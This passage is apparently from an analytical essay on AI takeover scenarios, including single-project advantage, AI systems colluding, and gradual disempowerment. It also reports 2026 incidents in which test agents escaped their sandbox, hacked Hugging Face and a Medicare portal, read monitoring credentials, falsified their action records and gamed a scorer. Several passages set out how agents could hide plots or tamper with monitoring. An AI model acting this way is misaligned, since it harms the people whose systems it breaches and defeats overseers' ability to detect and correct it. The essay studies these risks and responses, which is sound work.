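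The usual objection is that rivals copy, trade and form coalitions, so a project could pull ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answers that the leader can use its own secrets as well as everything its rivals publish. Secrets do leak, but slowly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. He thinks a coalition to share AI research would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because the research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. A coalition that did succeed would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. That is true by definition, but it gives little support to the fear of a single rogue system, since the coalition's members could check one another's AI.

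Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas. If a project is one year ahead while capability doubles every year, it is twice as capable as its rival. If public research then cuts the doubling time to four months for everyone, the leader is still only about twice as capable, and its lead has shrunk to four months. To stay a year ahead, and so become eight times as capable as its rival, it would have to make many of the discoveries itself and keep them secret.

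He still thinks a lead of between four months and three years would probably be enough if a project could keep it. He also thinks a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Few industries are that concentrated, but frontier AI might be.

If the leading project's AI has goals its makers did not intend, this route ends as Bostrom's argument does, with an agent that has escaped human control. The AI is less likely to get that far than in Bostrom's argument, because the project's smaller lead gives rivals more chances to stop it. If the AI obeys its owners, a few people dominate everyone else, which could be a disaster, but people would still control the AI. The two cases can also combine. Kokotajlo mostly imagines a company's AI systems taking over the company, which then takes over a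 government through lobbying and activism instead of war.

### Many systems acting together

Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* describes how AI systems that seek influence could become common without anyone wanting them. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because doing good work leads people to trust it with more. If developers then favour systems that seem nice, they may be selecting for the ability to seem nice.

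Christiano does not know how often this would happen, and he gives a reason for optimism. Developers improve AI by making small changes to systems that already work, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

In Christiano's scenario, the influence-seekers behave well for years. Eventually people depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few systems to misbehave, which worsens the crisis and makes other systems fail. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. The failure could also be quiet: military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. One commenter complained that readers thought the story involved no armed force. Christiano agreed that force matters,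 but he expects people to lose control before machines could defeat a united humanity in open war.

For AI systems to cooperate with one another against people, four things would have to be true:

1. Each system expects to gain more by joining the others than by continuing to work for people.
2. The systems can find partners without alerting people, or they react to the same event in the same way.
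3. Each expects the others to keep their side of the bargain once people have lost power.
4. The systems that remain loyal to people are too few or too weak to prevent it.

Shared goals would make the first condition easy to meet. Without shared goals, people can also offer AI systems things such as electricity, spare parts and a promise to keep a system running, but these offers lose value as AI runs more of the economy. Another commenter on Christiano's post objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and would therefore police the rest. A catastrophe can also be hard to recover from and still be unlikely, as with every national leader launching a coup on the same day.

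One reply to this objection is that in China's warlord era, many military commanders seized power at around the same time without any strong agreement. This suggests that the third condition may be unnecessary, because people could lose control if the systems merely stopped obeying at around the same time. But the warlords then fought one another for years. If AI systems did the same, people would have a chance to side with some against others.

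How likely a plot among AI systems is to stay secret depends on how alike the systems are. Suppose each system that learns of a plot has a 1% chance of reporting it. If those chances are independent, a plot among ten systems has a 90% chance of staying secret, and a plot among 500 has less than a 1% chance. But if all 500 are copies of one model, they may all report it or all keep quiet, and the plot could be almost as likely to stay secret with 500 members as with one. Relying on several unrelated models is therefore safer in this respect than relying on copies of one.

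AI systems might also be better than people at making binding promises. One commenter suggests that they could merge their goals and so avoid the usual difficulties of cooperation. To do that safely, each system would need to verify the others' goals, which AI developers cannot yet do reliably with their own models.

This route still ends with agents escaping control, but there are many of them, and they start from positions that people gave them. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that the most likely dangerous world is one where very few people understand the most important fields. A conspiracy would be easier to hide there, and people might lose their influence even without one.

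### Getting what people can measure

Christiano's post begins with a slower failure that involves no plot by AI systems. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. People can use it to learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Police can reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and investors can grow richer on paper without gaining real control over resources. Machine learning would make society much better at reaching the measurable goal in each of these cases.

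People would correct the measures for a while. If companies raised profits by manipulating customers, regulators could add a rule against it. But Christiano expects the system to become too complex for people to correct without AI, and the AI doing the correcting would also be pursuing something measurable. Reformers would sense that something was wrong without knowing what to change. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer at first.

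Institutions have long used bad metrics and have survived many of them. Christiano's prediction also requires AI to improve at measurable tasks faster than it helps people think about everything else. If AI advisers became good at explaining a policy's long-term effects, the gap between the two might stay small. But it is harder to train AI to give that kind of advice, because nobody can score it quickly.

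### The economy, culture and the state

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how people might hand over power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that didn't need human workers. If AI could do the work, institutions would have less reason to look after people, and people would have less power to make them.

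Workers earn wages and spend them, so companies make what workers want. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work, the wages stop and so does most of the spending. Competition drives the change, because a company whose managers check every decision would lose to one that lets AI decide faster. People might also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make employers need AI sooner. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete, so high wages early on would be weak evidence of safety.

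The mild outcome is relative disempowerment. Suppose total spending grows by 20% a year and the part that people direct grows by 3%, starting from 70% of the total. After twenty years, people would spend 80% more than before but direct only about 3% of the total. In the extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford to live. Owning shares would not necessarily preserve people's influence. English landowners started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

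Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now, every idea has needed people to spread it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to content could keep an idea circulating without people. A small example began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. News stories and social media posts about it ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was slight and people did much of the spreading, but the pattern persists partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

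People might enjoy this culture. AI companions can be endlessly patient, and AI could produce songs and stories to suit each person's taste. Kulveit and colleagues compare the mild outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them.

States need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This has pushed even autocratic governments to educate their populations, and in South Korea and Taiwan that helped bring about democracy two generations later. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by taxes on AI companies to behave the same way. Automated police and soldiers would remove another check, since human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections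 might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, interpreted them and advised the politicians who passed them.

Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue. But oil is an incomplete comparison for AI, because Norway's government still needs people to run its offices and defend the country, and a fully automated state would not.

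Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another only moves the problem. For example, if the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on payments from a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely all this is, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. Critch's figure is a personal judgement about a chain of events with no close precedent, and the mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues describe do not imply a probability that high.

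### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, overwhelming event, usually caused by a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh attributes this view to Toby Ord, who wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". An accumulative catastrophe comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

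Her main scenario combines five kinds of harm: manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and rights violations. An invented example shows why such harms can be worse together. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of becoming severe in a given year, and society can survive two severe harms in one year but not three. The yearly chance of collapse is then 0.9%. If AI triples the chance of each harm to 30%, the chance of collapse rises about nineteenfold, to 16%. The size of this increase depends on the threshold, and nobody knows how many severe harms a real society could withstand.

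The speed of AI progress does not determine whether a catastrophe is decisive or accumulative. Christiano's correlated automation failure would be decisive even though it follows years of gradual change. Gradual disempowerment is accumulative, but it does not require the final collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, since people could lose their influence while the economy was booming.

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the distinction to criticise a model of AI risk by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. She argues that the model leaves out accumulative risks, and that including them would make it more complicated. The argument from an intelligence explosion also leaves out these risks, so rejecting every step of it gives no reason to think an accumulative catastrophe is unlikely.

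### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. Society slides towards disaster in these scenarios with little organised opposition, though history suggests there would be more. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The people AI displaces now are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

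These cases show that people resist new technology, but they are weaker evidence that resistance works, since the looms and threshing machines spread anyway. Jedlička grants that today's protests are too small to stop AI. He also expects resistance to face opposition, because everyone whose income depends on AI would have a reason to defend it. He therefore predicts conflict and sudden changes of direction, possibly before the most advanced AI exists. That undermines the picture of a smooth decline, but a violent struggle over AI could be dangerous too.

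The timing of resistance matters more than its size. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so the same strike would be far more effective when AI does 20% of the work than when it does 95%. Kulveit and colleagues could accept most of Jedlička's history and reply that methods like strikes will stop working. For Jedlička to be right about the outcome, people would have to act while they still had leverage and secure protections that would outlast it.

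Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the United States, the European Union and China have different laws and traditions and will adopt AI at different speeds. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that kept people in charge would grow more slowly and lose influence to those that did not. The pressure is strongest in the armed forces, where refusing to use better AI can look irresponsible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. Countries have selfish reasons to want this, but would need a way to check that the others complied.

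*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. In that period, people who use AI well would gain influence over people who don't. Total human influence might hardly change, so measures of it might not detect the start of the process, and the people gaining influence would have little reason to stop it.

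### Whether this is still an escape

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned that people could hand over power to AI systems, which they contrast with AI systems breaking free. Each system might do exactly what its owner asked, and none would need to seek power. This argument therefore doesn't depend on the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, or on a large gap in ability between AI and people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent behind it.

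*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises a more precise vocabulary from the philosopher Adam Bales. AI systems dominate people if they actively exercise power over them, incapacitate people if they undermine people's power to get what they want, and disenfranchise people if AI plays the key role in deciding humanity's future. A takeover by one system or by many would be domination. Relative disempowerment is mainly disenfranchisement, and absolute disempowerment also involves incapacitation.

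Disenfranchisement is a weaker conclusion than a takeover, and some people might not mind it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. Most people have no control over how a power grid works, for example, but when it fails them they can complain, change supplier or vote for a different energy policy. Whether delegating to AI is harmful depends on whether people keep options like these.

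It also depends on whether the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so dependence on AI or a period of delegation is not enough. Most of the mechanisms in *Gradual Disempowerment* explain how people could become dependent. The case for permanence relies mainly on the loss of strikes, taxes and revolt as sources of pressure, and on AI-run security forces that could stop people from recovering them. A society could become heavily dependent on AI while its soldiers were still human and its voters could still reverse the delegation.

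## Whether slower progress would leave time to respond

If AI never causes an intelligence explosion, people should have more time to notice dangerous systems and correct them, which is much of why rejecting the singularity hypothesis is reassuring. But people would still have to notice a problem, understand it, agree on a response and carry it out before the damage becomes permanent, and extra time may not help equally with each step.

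Slower progress puts more years between generations of AI, but it does not make the systems act more slowly. A break-in that takes AI agents three days takes that long whether developers spent two years or thirty building the agents.

### Why extra time should help

With more time, people can learn more from the failures of weak systems before strong ones arrive. Suppose each round of testing and repair removes half of the dangerous flaws in a type of AI system. One round before the next generation arrives would leave half of the flaws, while ten rounds would leave about 0.1%.

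When growth is slower, developers also give up less capability by being cautious. If capability doubles every four months, a developer that stops work for six months ends up with a system about a third as capable as it would otherwise have had. With a doubling time of five years, the same pause leaves the system only 7% less capable.

Defenders can also use AI to search their own software for weaknesses and to read far more records than human staff could, but attackers have the same tools. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between the discovery of a software weakness and its first use in an attack had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* (2026). On those figures, a defender who takes a month to repair a weakness would once have finished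 more than two years before the first attack, but would now finish about four weeks after it.

### Why it might not be enough

The calculation about testing assumes that tests can reveal every flaw. This would be false if the system were deceptively aligned, because it would behave well in tests. If tests cannot reveal 5% of the flaws, ten rounds leave about 5.1% of them and a hundred rounds leave 5%. More time for testing then makes almost no difference until someone invents a better test.

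Competition could also leave too little time to respond. Even when a pause barely sets back a company's AI capabilities, the company may lose customers to a rival that releases a product first. And slower progress gives people longer to become dependent on AI, as in scenarios of gradual disempowerment, until switching off a flawed system seems worse than living with it.

Safety work may take longer than the growth it has to match. Let AI capability double every D years, and let the level of capability that people can reliably supervise double every S years. If the two start out equal, then after t years AI exceeds what people can supervise by a factor of

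2^(t/D − t/S)

If AI capability doubles every five years and safety work every ten, starting from the same level, AI is ahead by a factor of 2 after ten years and 32 after fifty. If both double every year, AI improves five times as fast as in the first case, but safety work keeps up. Slower AI progress is therefore safer only if safety work does not slow down with it. Passing laws and training inspectors take about the same time however fast AI improves, so slower progress allows more of both to be done before AI reaches a given level. Safety research that relies on capable AI assistants might slow down too.

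### The attack on Hugging Face

Two incidents in 2026 show how long people took to notice and respond. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, and had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
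|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the message board, and they let the test continue |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI repairs its systems after the agents cause an outage, then restarts the tests |
| July 8 | Agents regain access to the internet and build a new message board |
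| July 11–13 | Agents break into the AI platform Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI had its first evidence more than six weeks before the attack and another warning two weeks before. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not realise how important the message board was, though another team had seen it in May. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

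So OpenAI had time to respond, but nobody connected the warnings. Slower progress would have helped only if the company had used the extra time to improve its supervision. It already had software that searches models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version in use by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own estimate, and by late August OpenAI had been able to study the attack.

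The attack left little time for human decisions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. That is about one every 12 seconds. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the pace of the July attack, agents could take about 150 more actions in that time. OpenAI says it eventually wants to fully automate shutdowns in severe cases.

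Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it responded fairly quickly. It stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and by July 25 had ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

Working out why the agents had done it took longer. The first explanation was that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, with about 700 joining the attack. These agents had already found a way to work out the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had not obtained in the intended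 way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained. A company that acted on the first explanation might have locked away the answers and left the agents' actual incentive in place.

The agents misbehaved during a test, rather than behaving well until testing ended. OpenAI found that their tendency to break into its systems could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. But the agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but people investigating an incident would rely on the same records.

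The investigation also shows the limits of using AI for defence. METR had so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The investigation mainly covered the week of the attack, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* (2026), called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has in accident investigations.

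### The Medicare breach

The other incident was smaller, and people took much longer to find it. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On September 10, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* (2026), citing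 Guardian Australia, adds that nobody raised the breach when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on September 1.

Nearly twelve weeks therefore passed between the breach and the email. For up to eight of those weeks, OpenAI did not know about the breach, and for the other four it knew but did not tell the government. By late September, the government had made the incident public and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had criticised the company's response (Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

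OpenAI traced the large, conspicuous attack on Hugging Face within nine days of its start, partly because the victim noticed it and said so. The quiet breach took about eight weeks to come to light. How soon people notice a failure seems to depend on how visible it is, and slower progress in AI does not change that. A system trying to avoid correction would also try to avoid being noticed.

OpenAI seems to have learned from the delay. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on October 6. He said that new monitoring had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another break-in within 48 hours, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza* (2026). Reporting time fell from twelve weeks to two days within a month, without any law requiring it, though one faster report doesn't establish a trend.

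### Temporary and permanent loss of control

In July, OpenAI could not stop its agents until it understood what they were doing, so the attack was at most a local and temporary loss of control. The Medicare breach is a weaker case because one agent exceeded the limits of an ordinary research task.

The incidents are strong evidence that local failures happen with today's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

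They are much weaker evidence about permanent loss of control. That would have required the agents to keep running after people tried to stop them, or people to depend on them too much to try. Neither happened. Activity on the message board fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. OpenAI could shut down the main model without disrupting its products, because the model was a research prototype that no customer used. Shutting down a model that managed hospital records or a power grid would be much harder.

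One part of the incident is relevant to whether a loss of control would be permanent. The agents gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Agents that could switch off such a tool or feed it false data might go undetected for much longer.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks a permanent takeover could begin with a hidden group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company. In the scenario she describes in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), the group tampers with the company's monitoring and draws in newer models. As the company hands over more of its work, the group gains control of the company and of future AI. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the same systems. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up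 the hidden group within six months, by the end of February 2027.

Cotra felt that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover. That fraction is hard to interpret because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. Her scenario also requires people to keep missing the hidden group as it grows, whereas in July they noticed after some weeks. Cotra replies that the July agents made little effort to hide from people, so the next group might not give such a clear warning. She also expects extremely rapid advances in AI, so her six months is not a forecast for a world of slow progress. Still, her scenario does not require an intelligence explosion, and slower progress would give the group more time to establish itself and people more time to find it.

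### Pauses, promises and laws

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and paused part of the training of its latest models. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents reached the internet through previously unknown weaknesses, which the company says it fixed before resuming training.

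Anthropic (2026) reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cyber tests by outside parties and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

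These decisions count against the view that competition makes any pause impossible. They don't show that companies would accept a long one, since OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. The pause also left some concerns unresolved. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on October 22, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since repaired the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

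Competition has had a clearer effect on promises about the future. In February 2026, months before the attack, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company loses most by pausing when the race is close, which may also be when safeguards are most likely to fall behind.

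Governments have mostly relied on voluntary action. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. Australia plans to go further. In November, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach, including mandatory safety standards, mandatory incident reporting and a regulator that can impose penalties. It is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent serious harm by AI. But at the start of December 2026 the legislation was still only planned for 2027, and Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* (2026) noted that companies could still decide whether to disclose such incidents.

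The next table gives the rise in AI capability during each of these delays at different rates of progress. It assumes, for illustration, that an Australian law takes effect at the end of 2027, 18 months after the breach.

| Delay | Capability doubles every 4 months | Every year | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days, from the start of the Hugging Face attack to its explanation | 5% | 2% | 0.3% |
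| 12 weeks, from the Medicare breach to the email | 60% | 17% | 3% |
| 18 months, from the Medicare breach to a law | 23-fold | 2.8-fold | 23% |

Slower progress makes the most difference in the bottom row. If capability doubles every four months, the law regulates systems about 23 times as capable as the one that prompted it. If it doubles every five years, the law arrives while similar systems are still in use. In the top row, capability rises little at any of these speeds, and the damage was done before OpenAI understood the attack. Without an intelligence explosion, legislators would therefore have a much better chance of keeping up, but it would help little for a staff member deciding at night whether to stop a test.

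### Starting early on a slow threat

A slower threat might justify waiting because, as Thorstad argues, today's safety methods may not fit future systems, and later generations will know more and be richer. Early work also takes money from other causes. In the Into AI Safety interview, he said that philanthropists in the effective altruism movement had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, towards AI safety and away from programmes that can save a life for about $5,000.

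The host, Jacob Haimes, put total spending on AI safety in 2024 at roughly $180 million, which would save 36,000 lives at $5,000 each. He also pointed out that this was very little compared with the roughly $150 billion of private investment in AI that year. Thorstad replied that what matters to these donors is how much good their next dollar could do elsewhere. He is right that the size of the AI industry does not make a donation to AI safety more effective.

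The best reason to start preparing early for a distant threat is that the work may take a long time. If a dangerous system is equally likely to appear at any time in the next fifty years, and preparing for it takes fifteen, people who start now have a 70% chance of being ready in time. If they wait ten years, their chance falls to 50%. Later generations may be richer, but money can't always shorten the work, because some steps can't begin until earlier ones have produced results.

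The strength of this reply depends on how likely early work is to remain useful. If the first ten years of work have a one-in-four chance of applying to the systems that eventually matter, starting now raises the chance of being ready by 5 percentage points, instead of the 20 it would add if the work were certain to apply. Whether that gain is worth the lives that the same money could save today depends on how likely and how bad the danger is, and on how much the extra preparation would reduce it.

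Some preparations are much more likely than others to remain useful. Reporting rules, investigators with a right of access and clear authority to shut a system down would be useful whatever kind of AI comes next. They would also help with failures like those of 2026, when Australia had no law requiring OpenAI to report the breach and the first notice went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The case for them therefore does not depend on a distant catastrophe. Thorstad's objection is stronger against technical research on the flaws of one kind of model, which could lose most of its value if later systems work differently.
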